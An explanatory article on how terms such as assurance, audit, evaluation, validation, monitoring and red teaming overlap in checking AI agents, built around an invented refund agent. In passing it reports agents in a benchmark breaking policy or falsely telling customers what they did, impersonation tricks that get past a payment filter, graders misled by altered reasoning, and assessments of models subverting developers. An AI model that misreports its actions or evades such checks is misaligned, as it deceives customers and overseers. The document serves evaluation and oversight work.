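# Assurance, evaluation and monitoring of AI agents: why the terms overlap and what has been proposed

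## What is being checked, and what is unstable about the words?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, usually by planning, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a shop's returns policy in one reply, while an agent handling the return looks up the order, reads the policy, writes to the customer, waits for an answer and then issues the refund. The people who build, buy and regulate such systems want to know whether they work and whether they are safe. Their terms for checking this include assurance, audit, evaluation, testing, verification, validation and monitoring, but they do not all use these terms in the same way.

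Researchers also disagree about what counts as an agent. The definition above is close to the one in *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on how to check agents. The review defines an agentic system as one that keeps state between steps and acts through tools or by delegating work. The system's relevant behaviour is the whole sequence of steps, which the review calls a trajectory.

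### Judging a trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of one run: every step, tool call and result. Mirto and colleagues write it as a finite ordered sequence:

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), (s₁, a₁, m₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ, mₙ))

Each s is the state at that step, such as the contents of the order database and the agent's memory. Each a is the action the agent took, which may be a message, a tool call, a handover to a person or a decision to stop. Each m holds notes about the step, such as a timestamp or the tool's name. The final answer is at most one entry in this sequence, and two runs can have the same final answer but differ in every other entry.

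The difference can be large in practice. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), simulates customer service, including refunds, for an airline and an online retailer, with one model playing the customer. Its usual score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the state that the correct tool calls would have produced. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models from 2025 on these tasks and kept the benchmark's verdicts. They then had GPT-5 read each transcript and check six other things, including whether the agent followed the company's policy, whether it described that policy accurately, and whether it had done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes, depending on the model and the domain, failed at least one of the six checks. The ranking also changed on the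 retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 on the usual score but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 when the six checks were included.

The exact figures warrant some caution. The authors read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94 per cent of them, but that check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models examined, and it was found to have the fewest violations. Under the stricter score, a misquoted rule disqualifies a success just as a forbidden payment does. But even by the lowest figure, more than a quarter of one model's successes involved some kind of violation, and checking only the end state would have revealed none of these violations.

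Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid paths that the designers did not foresee. One of the company's Claude models failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) argues for inspecting trajectories but concedes that comparing a run with a single approved path can misjudge it, and that writing out every acceptable path is impractical. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) states that evaluation of these agents must cover trajectories, but it scores only the final state, to keep the scoring simple and comparable with published results.

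The disagreement is only about how many steps to prescribe. Anthropic's own sketch of an evaluation for a refund task sets conditions on the trajectory, requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity, capping the payment at $100 and limiting the conversation to ten turns.

### Seven words in plain terms

Testing means measuring a specified characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure. Evaluation is broader and means determining how far a system meets a set of criteria, by tests or other means, although many AI researchers use the word only for benchmark scores. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against the needs of its intended use. An agent that exactly follows a badly written refund policy would pass verification and fail validation. US government documents often group these four terms under the abbreviation TEVV, as in the *Outline*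 (2025) for a proposed TEVV standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Monitoring means observing a system in operation. An audit is an examination against stated criteria, often by someone independent of the developer.

Assurance is harder to compare with the other terms because it names a purpose more than a procedure. To assure someone is to give them justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, an international vocabulary standard, bases the idea on an assurance case, which is a set of claims with the argument and evidence that support them. Some people use "assurance" for every activity that contributes to such confidence, including those the other six words describe.

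### A constructed example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop runs an agent that issues refunds to customers. Shop policy lets the agent refund up to $100 once it has confirmed the customer's identity and found the order. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. The shop arranges six checks.

| Check | What happens | Words that could fairly name it |
|---|---|---|
| Release suite | Before each new version goes live, engineers run it on 300 scripted refund requests and score every run | Testing, evaluation, verification, validation |
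| Adversarial exercise | Five people spend a week trying to trick the agent into improper refunds | Testing, evaluation, audit |
| Payment filter | A program inspects each payment before it leaves and blocks any that breaks the policy | Monitoring, verification, assurance |
| Weekly log review | Two employees read 50 of the week's trajectories and mark them against a checklist | Monitoring, evaluation, audit |
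| Outside examination | An independent firm compares three months of records with the refund policy | Audit, verification, evaluation, assurance |
| Written argument | The shop explains to a regulator why the agent is safe enough to handle money, citing the other five checks | Assurance, validation, evaluation |

Running the release suite is testing because it follows a fixed procedure, and evaluation because it scores the agent against criteria. Anthropic's guide treats the two as the same, defining an evaluation as "a test for an AI system". Whether running the suite is verification or validation depends on where the 300 requests came from. If the engineers wrote them from the policy, they are checking a specification, which is verification, but if they took them from old complaints to see whether customers get what they need, they are closer to validation. A real suite would probably include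 both kinds of request.

Most people in the field would call the adversarial exercise red teaming, a test in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. "Audit" is a less obvious name for it, but Anthropic uses "alignment auditing agents" for models that stress-test other models through long hostile conversations. Cao and colleagues call their automated scoring of transcripts a "behavioral audit". Neither use requires an outside examiner, so the word applies as well to the shop's two employees with their checklist as to the independent firm.

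The payment filter is a runtime monitor, a mechanism that watches a run in progress and can flag or block a step. It also compares each payment with a written rule, which is verification, and engineers who study such mechanisms use both the terms "runtime verification" and "runtime assurance". The weekly log review is monitoring in the plain sense, because it observes the agent in operation. Yet Anthropic's guide lists manual transcript review separately from production monitoring, which it describes as tracking metrics and errors in live systems, so an engineer who followed that list would not call the employees' log review monitoring.

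The outside examination can be called an audit, verification or assurance, depending on whether one has in mind the examiner's independence, the comparison with a rule or the confidence the owners hope to gain. The written argument is an assurance case, and Mirto and colleagues count assurance cases as one family of validation evidence. They use "validation" very broadly. Their first condition for including a paper, headed "Validation relevance", accepts work on testing, verification, runtime monitoring, assurance, benchmarking and several other activities. By that standard, all six of the shop's checks are validation.

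### Jingle and jangle

The table contains two different faults, both of which psychologists named long ago. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, estimated that at least 90 per cent of what school achievement tests and intelligence tests measured was the same. Teachers nevertheless compared a child's "achievement" with the same child's "intelligence" as if the two scores were separate facts. Kelley called this the jangle fallacy, which means assuming that two expressions refer to different things because they sound different.

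Kelley also described an older idea, the jingle fallacy, in which people treat different things as alike because they share a name. He took the idea from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1904 had credited the name to a Professor Aikins. Kelley's example was "college student", which covers part-time and full-time students, new entrants and graduates. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give modern examples from personality research. Two questionnaires are both labelled "orderliness", although one may measure spontaneity instead, and the statement "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure "grit" in one place and "conscientiousness" in another.

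In the refund example, "monitoring" is a jingle, a single word used for two different checks. The payment filter stops an improper refund before the money leaves. The weekly log review may find the same refund six days later, but only if it is among the 50 trajectories sampled. A regulator who hears that the shop monitors its payments cannot tell which check it has.

The release suite illustrates the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that things differ because their names do. One team reports the suite as testing, another as evaluation, and the compliance office files it under validation. The regulator then sees three lines of evidence, all from the same 300 runs, and may give them the weight of three independent checks.

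Kelley allowed that closely related words can draw a fine distinction, as in "He is fearful but not cowardly", as long as the difference is the point at issue. Likewise, "verification" and "validation" can both describe a single test suite if the speaker means to distinguish conformity with the policy from usefulness to the customer.

Jingle may be the easier of the two faults to overlook. *Beyond redundancy*, a paper on the spread of overlapping concepts in psychology, observes that researchers have paid more attention to jangle than to shared terms that hide real distinctions, partly because standard statistical tools can detect redundant measures. The names of the two faults also get confused. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which examines AI-based measures of social concepts, warns that two papers may both report a measure of "bias" while tracking different mixtures of things. It cites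 Kelley and calls this a textbook setting for the jangle fallacy, but Kelley used "jingle" for one label applied to different things.

The comparison with psychology is limited because "audit" and "evaluation" name activities, which have no scores to compare. A psychologist who suspects that two tests measure the same trait can give both to the same people and correlate the scores. But to decide whether two teams mean the same thing by their words, someone has to find out what each team did. Even in psychology, Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies* that the field still lacks effective ways to prevent the two fallacies, and that ordinary systematic reviews do not detect them.

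### The claim that the terminology is unstable

In a review first posted in July 2026, Mirto and colleagues write that "the terminology of agentic AI validation is unstable" and that terms such as "assurance," "evaluation" and "monitoring" span overlapping research programmes. The review is a systematic mapping study, which classifies and counts publications by a documented procedure without pooling their results.

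The statement appears in their limitations section as a reason why their search may have missed relevant papers, along with inconsistent database records and new terms that appeared after their March 2026 cut-off. They give no count or citation for it. They do not record how often authors use "monitoring" for a mechanism that blocks actions and how often for a later reading of logs, or how many names the literature has for a release suite. The statement deserves some weight because they had just screened several thousand records, but it is their judgement, not a finding of their study.

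It also combines two claims that need different evidence. Overlap means that several communities use one word for different work, or different words for the same work, at the same time. Instability, read strictly, means that usage is changing. A vocabulary can overlap for decades without changing, and a reader who learned each community's habits would then have little trouble. The refund example shows only that overlap is possible under reasonable definitions. To show how common it is, a researcher would have to sample papers, note which activity each author means by each word, and count the mismatches. To show instability, the researcher would have to do the same with papers from different years. Mirto and colleagues did neither, but they did publish two kinds of indirect evidence: their search queries and record counts, and the labels that two reviewers independently gave to the same 262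 papers.

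## What does "assurance" mean to engineers, auditors and governments?

Engineers, accountants and UK officials each used "assurance" in their own way before AI agents were widely used. If the shop in the refund example asked for assurance, an engineer would write an argument that the agent is safe enough, and an accountant would sign an opinion on what the agent did last quarter. A UK official would count both documents, and the tests that support them, as assurance.

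### The engineer's argument

The engineering meaning comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard on systems and software assurance. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". An assurance case sets out those grounds and must state the claim, the evidence and the assumptions behind its argument.

The standard requires a claim to name a property, limit both its value and the uncertainty about that value, and state the period and conditions for which the claim holds. Working engineers often write looser claims. "The agent is safe" would not meet the standard, because nobody could show it to be true or false. For the refund agent, a claim that does might be that, over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 1,000 refund requests will end in a payment that breaks the refund policy, with 90 per cent confidence, provided that the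 policy, the model and the payment system stay the same.

Suppose the agent attempted no improper payment in the 300 scripted runs of the release suite. If the true rate of improper attempts were p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The suite therefore supports only a rate below about 1 in 100, with 95 per cent confidence. To support the claimed rate of below 1 in 1,000 in the same way, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs.

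They could test the payment filter instead. If it blocks all 60 improper payments in a test, the same calculation puts its miss rate below about 5 per cent. An improper payment leaves the shop only if the agent attempts it and the filter misses it, so the combined rate is below 1 per cent × 5 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, which meets the claim with some margin. Each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so they can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

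But the multiplication is valid only if the scripted requests resemble real ones and the 60 test payments resemble the improper payments that the agent would attempt. The case has to include both assumptions, and the one about the payments is doubtful. A filter can compare an amount with a limit, but it may be unable to detect that a stranger has persuaded the agent to treat them as the account holder. If someone in the shop's adversarial exercise obtained a payment this way, the 5 per cent figure would not apply to impersonation. The shop would then have to find evidence about its identity checks or narrow the claim.

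The shop's own engineers can write all of this, since the standard doesn't require an outsider. Its part on assurance cases sets requirements for their structure and contents but not their quality, so a badly argued case can still conform.

### The accountant's opinion

For accountants, assurance is a kind of engagement with rules about who takes part. The main international standard for engagements that don't concern financial statements is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It requires a responsible party (here the shop's management), an independent practitioner, and intended users, such as the bank that handles the shop's payments. The practitioner gathers evidence, compares the subject with suitable criteria and writes a conclusion meant to raise the users' confidence.

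Management might begin by stating that the agent's refunds from April to June complied with the refund policy in all material respects. The criteria would be the policy's rules. The firm would draw a sample of refunds, look for a record of each identity check, test whether anyone could switch off the payment filter and question the people who run it. It would then write a report of a few pages identifying management's statement, the criteria and the level of assurance, summarising the work and giving the firm's conclusion.

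The firm can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, it does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that management's statement is fairly stated. For limited assurance, it does less work, often relying on enquiries and comparisons of figures, and reports only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Neither level corresponds to a percentage, so a reader can't compare either with the engineers' 90 per cent.

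The accountant's report also covers a past period, April to June, while the engineers' claim concerned the next six months. A new model version in July would leave the accountant's opinion correct but much less useful. If the agent had skipped hundreds of identity checks, the firm would give a qualified or adverse conclusion, but it would still have carried out an assurance engagement. An engineer who found the same thing would have to admit that there was no assurance for the claim.

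An audit of a company's financial statements is an assurance engagement that provides reasonable assurance. ISAE 3000 excludes these audits only because they have their own standards.

### The UK government's umbrella

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as providing ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". The companies that develop or deploy a system can do this, as can a third party. By that description, each of the shop's six checks could count as assurance. The department's 2024 introductory guide lists bias audits, compliance audits, conformity assessments and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) among assurance techniques.

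UK policy also uses "assurance" to refer to an industry. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and puts their gross value added, roughly the value of their output minus the cost of their inputs, at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market, so much of it would lack the independent practitioner that an accountant's assurance engagement requires.

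A broad definition suits a department that wants to help a young industry grow, but it is less useful to the shop's bank, which needs to know who examined the agent, against what criteria, and how thoroughly. The roadmap comes from a previous government, so its forecasts and plans may not reflect current policy.

### Where researchers divide assurance from audit

Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) observed in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* that validation, verification, testing and assurance "might have been used interchangeably in literature". They proposed defining AI assurance as a process, applied at every stage of engineering, that ensures a system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair.

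Under this definition, a process counts as assurance only if it succeeds. If the refund agent treated some customers unfairly, no process applied to it would have been assurance, however careful, and an accountant's work that ended in an adverse conclusion could not be called assurance. The definition also relies on "valid" and "verified", two of the ideas that the paper set out to distinguish from assurance. The paper says that people had rarely applied the term to conventional software, but an international standard for software assurance cases had existed since 2011.

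In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" to cover both sides of an existing distinction between process audits, which examine how an organisation governs and builds its systems, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the system itself. They reserve "audit" for the technology-oriented kind, which looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is more punitive. Assurance also covers the processes that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to help the organisation improve. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what this paper calls assurance.

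They borrow the distinction from business accounting, where they say an audit checks the accuracy of statements and records, while assurance examines the processes behind them. Accounting standards don't separate the terms this way. A financial audit is one form of assurance, and auditors have to understand the client's internal controls. In the United States, auditors of larger listed companies also give an opinion on those controls.

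The point about timing works better as a description of common practice than as a definition. Outsiders often can't get hold of a system until it is on sale, which would explain why many published audits come late. But Kim and colleagues themselves cite a framework for internal audits that run throughout development.

They prefer the friendlier word for a practical reason. Earlier research had found that AI audits seldom lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and overlook the organisation around it. A company may be more willing to open its processes to someone who has come to help. However, accountants' ethics rules treat helping as a danger, because a practitioner who advises a client on its controls and then gives an opinion on them is judging their own work. Kim and colleagues describe assurance as "continuously working with stakeholders to mitigate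 risks", which an accountant would probably call consulting. They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes a colleague from another department.

By Kim and colleagues' definitions, the outside firm in the refund example is doing an audit when it compares three months of records with the policy. If it also interviews the engineers about how they chose their 300 test requests, it is doing assurance. Under ISAE 3000, either job could be an assurance engagement if an independent practitioner gives a conclusion at a stated level of assurance.

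Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early evidence that the framework is usable and reveals problems. Their choice of the word "assurance" depends on organisations cooperating more with it than with an "audit", which they did not test. There is a good case for examining processes as well as outputs, but "process and technology audit" would describe the same work and be less confusing to accountants.

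### Conformity assessment in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "conformity assessment" as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, so it would normally require an assessment for an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not for the shop's refund agent.

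The company that provides the recruitment agent would carry out the assessment itself, without having to involve an outsider. It would check its quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which allows the product onto the EU market.

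Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated, unless the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. The notified body examines the documentation and the quality management system, then audits the provider periodically to check that it keeps to that system. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for those products.

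An audit can form part of a conformity assessment, but auditors can work to any stated criteria, at any time, and report a mixed result. The law sets the requirements for a conformity assessment, which must take place before sale and again after a substantial modification, and which determines whether the provider may sell the system. An employer could infer from a CE mark on the recruitment agent that the provider had accepted legal responsibility, but not that anyone independent had assessed the agent.

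The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and does not require conformity assessment of the models themselves. Outside checks of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, still depend largely on agreements between the developers and the evaluators.

### Names for outside checks of frontier models

In 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published that October, uses the term "evaluators". It announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The METR team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants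 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors". Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, called its part in the scheme a step towards "embedded evaluations" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

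Readers can infer little from whether a document uses "evaluation" or "assessment". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models" that confirm or add evidence to safety claims, but it also counts reviews of OpenAI's own methods as third-party assessments. Another OpenAI post gives nearly the same definition for "third party evaluations".

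METR's role at OpenAI has a more specific name, "alignment assessment". OpenAI says, in a description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developers did not intend, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The name describes what METR will assess but does not specify what it may see or publish.

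METR's other work in 2026 shows how much those terms can vary. In June, METR (2026) published a "predeployment evaluation" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of a company document. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for another of OpenAI's assessors.

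| Work | Name used | What the outsiders can see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Predeployment evaluation | The model and its raw reasoning, through a software interface, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | The whole post, which needed OpenAI's approval |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | Review | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review, by veto, or any part of it |
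| METR on Anthropic, November | Independent assessment | Extensive non-public data, including a private version of the risk report | Any non-public information, though METR may disclose that it was redacted |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Embedded evaluation | Agreed material on training, testing and internal use | Confidential information, and some of what employees tell the team |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Embedded assessment | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

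"Embedded" means that the outsiders work inside the company, but it doesn't specify how much they can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing needs "employee-equivalent access" to be meaningful. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides scoped access, which may be why its November title includes the word "towards".

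The term "independent" is no more reliable. METR called its June work on GPT-5.6 Sol an independent external evaluation, but explained in a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required approval of the post. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These conditions concern money, personnel and publication, and an organisation can be independent of the company in one of these respects but not in another.

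The largest difference in publication rights is between two documents that are both called reviews. Anthropic could have blocked publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' October review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later and was written with far more access. Anthropic could redact non-public information from it, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

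Greater access did not produce a report that outsiders could check. METR disclosed in the accompanying assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, let OpenAI request redaction of confidential evidence, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, and Apollo may report any refusal. The main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, so an accountant would hesitate to call it assurance, which is meant for users outside the responsible party.

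In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that "auditing" is the right ambition yet. Cotra argues that AI companies' statements about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. The older traditions of accounting and engineering both support this point, because an accountant needs suitable criteria before accepting an engagement and an engineer needs a claim with limits.

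OpenAI has gone some way towards supplying such claims by asking Apollo to assess four, including "Training did not incentivize subversion" and "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". Unlike "the model is safe", these are claims that evidence could count against. But an engineer working from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 would still want to know what counts as an attempt, which period the claim covers and how much uncertainty OpenAI would accept.

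## What does "evaluation" cover, and how does it relate to testing, validation and red teaming?

Evidence about claims like OpenAI's comes mostly from what AI developers call evaluations. In the narrow sense, an evaluation is a benchmark run that produces a score, such as 61 per cent of tasks solved. In the broad sense, it is any systematic assessment of an AI system, such as reading its logs or running an experiment with its users. The shop in the refund example could tell its bank that it had "evaluated" the agent after running the release suite for an afternoon, or after studying what happened to its customers for six months.

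### A glossary of evaluation terms

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) records both senses in its glossary. The paper gives 33 guidelines for randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. Each glossary entry gives the paper's definition and a note on how others use the term and where confusion may arise.

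In its broad sense, "evaluation" means any systematic assessment of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or effects in the world. People often use the word as if it named a single method, or as a synonym for benchmarking. Developers and safety researchers commonly shorten it to "evals", which usually means automated benchmark-style tests but sometimes includes red teaming and studies of human users. A model can therefore "pass evals" even if nobody has measured how it affects the people who use it.

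"Baseline" can mean a measurement of the same people before they had the AI system, or of a separate group who never had it. Suppose the shop's staff took ten minutes to settle a complaint before the shop introduced the agent and seven minutes afterwards. The agent may have caused the improvement, but so may a shorter complaint form introduced the same month. Only a control group that used the new form without the agent would separate the two explanations.

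Several entries concern "uplift", which AI safety researchers use for an increase in what a person can do with AI, often to cause harm, as when a novice tries to make a biological weapon. Researchers who study productivity use it for any gain in human performance. In machine learning, "uplift modelling" means estimating which individuals will respond most to an intervention. The paper also reports conflicting uses among leading organisations. RAND, a US research institute, counted any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied uplift studies to harmful tasks, and OpenAI used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next. The paper favours "treatment effect", because a trial may show that an AI system slows people down or makes their performance worse.

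These notes show where confusion is possible but not how often it occurs. The authors cite particular documents for "uplift", but they give no count to support their claim about what "evals" most often means. They also advocate trials, which affects how they describe the alternatives. For example, they say that "program evaluation" often refers to something much less rigorous than a trial, like a simple before-and-after comparison, but economists routinely use the term for randomised trials of public programmes.

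The entry on benchmarks fits agents poorly. It defines a benchmark evaluation as an assessment of a model's outputs against a fixed test set, and contrasts it with red teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial. In τ-bench the tasks are fixed, but the simulated customer responds to whatever the agent says, so the conversation can differ from run to run. If the shop instructed a simulated customer like this one to lie about its identity, the exercise would have fixed tasks and scores, like a benchmark, and an adversary, like red teaming.

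### "The agent was validated"

"Validation" and "verification" are harder to interpret than "evaluation", because several fields have given them precise meanings that don't match. In software engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. If the shop's specification allows returns for 30 days, an engineer verifies the agent by checking that it refuses a return on day 31. Validation might reveal that people who receive a gift bought in November can't return it after Christmas, which is a fault in the specification.

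Machine-learning engineers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions and settings, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Validation in this sense is part of building the system. The refund agent's developers might try 20 wordings of its instructions on the same 100 past requests and keep the wording with the highest score. Suppose every version would really handle 90 per cent of requests correctly, and the versions make their mistakes independently. The best of the 20 would then score about 95 per cent on average, through luck alone. The developers would need to test that version on fresh requests to get a fair estimate of its accuracy.

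In formal methods, which treat programs as mathematical objects, verification means proof. An engineer first writes the required property as a formula. For the shop's payment filter, it might be:

for every payment x: released(x) → (amount(x) ≤ 100 or approved(x))

This means that if the filter releases a payment, either the amount is at most $100 or a member of staff has approved it. A test with 60 payments checks 60 values of x, while a proof covers every possible value. But the proof applies only to the property in the formula, which doesn't restrict who receives the money, so the proof would still hold if an impostor talked the agent into a $90 refund.

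Engineers can use formal proof to constrain an agent even when they can't prove anything about its behaviour. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which engineers formally verify a policy for what the agent may do. They do this before deployment, and a checker then compares each action the agent proposes with that policy. The demanding proof is needed only once, because each later check is just a comparison. Richard, Frase and colleagues caution that a goal stated in ordinary language is less specific than a provable property, so the method suits limits on the agent's behaviour better than the mission itself.

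*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses "verification" differently, to mean an independent party's confirmation that researchers shared what they said they shared, and that their code runs and produces the results they reported. If an outside firm reran the shop's release suite and got the same scores, it would have verified the shop's report in this sense, even if the agent had failed half the requests. The refund policy uses the word in its everyday sense when it requires the agent to verify each customer's identity.

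When the shop tells its bank that "the agent was validated", the bank learns very little. A software engineer would take this to mean that someone had compared the agent with customers' needs. A machine-learning engineer might mean that the developers had used 100 requests to pick a version before any final test. In the broad usage of Mirto and colleagues, any of the shop's six checks would count as validation.

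Validation can also apply to the tool used to evaluate an agent. When one model grades another's trajectories, Richard and colleagues say that developers must validate the grader before relying on its results. They cite an experiment in which researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the grader's false positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. A company could validate its grader thoroughly and then find that the agent fails.

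### Red teaming

People disagree about the purpose of red teaming as well as its boundaries. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used a red team to play the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later adopted the term for simulated attacks on an organisation. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

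In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this definition left almost every practical question open, including who should take part, what they should look for and what should happen to the results. They examined six publicised exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers.

The six exercises had little in common. Some used hand-picked experts, some used paid crowdworkers or visitors to a hacker conference, and some used language models to attack other language models. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises continued for six or seven months before release. Some exercises targeted specific risks, such as those to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. In one of these general exercises, some testers with limited time kept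 returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce. Some early work that its participants called red teaming was mainly open-ended exploration of what a model could do, which would count as capability evaluation under the glossary's definitions.

All six red-teaming exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases, and it was often hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

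Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by method. In 42 papers, people used AI models to help generate attacks or find errors, and in 20 papers they worked by hand. A further 28 papers covered attacks on a specific part of the system, such as its training data, and 14 used an automated search that kept altering a prompt until it caused a failure. They concluded that the literature had no agreed definition of red teaming.

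The survey somewhat overstates the disagreement. Feffer and colleagues searched for both "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", because they considered the techniques similar in spirit, and then wrote that researchers had described all these approaches as red teaming. Part of the variety therefore comes from their decision to group the papers. The six exercises are better evidence of inconsistent practice, although they involved chat models and are several years old.

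Majumdar and colleagues think the usual meaning of red teaming is too narrow. They describe it as a critical-thinking exercise that should challenge the assumptions behind a system, and they divide it into two levels. Model-level red teaming, which most AI companies do, looks for flaws in the model. System-level red teaming covers seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, and involves lawyers, managers and policy specialists as well as engineers. The five people who spend a week trying to trick the refund agent are doing something close to model-level red teaming. A system-level team would have asked, before anyone wrote code, whether the shop needed an agent that could pay out money at all.

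The same paper places red teaming within TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), citing the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which treats AI red teaming as a subset of AI TEVV. The classification fits the week of attempted tricks, which is a test. It is harder to reconcile with the paper's wider definition of red teaming, because there is nothing to test while a team is still debating whether to build the agent. One could stretch "validation", which concerns what users need, to include that debate, but many people would call it risk assessment or design review. In the same recommendation, the paper also tells organisations to "pair" red teaming with testing, as if they were separate activities.

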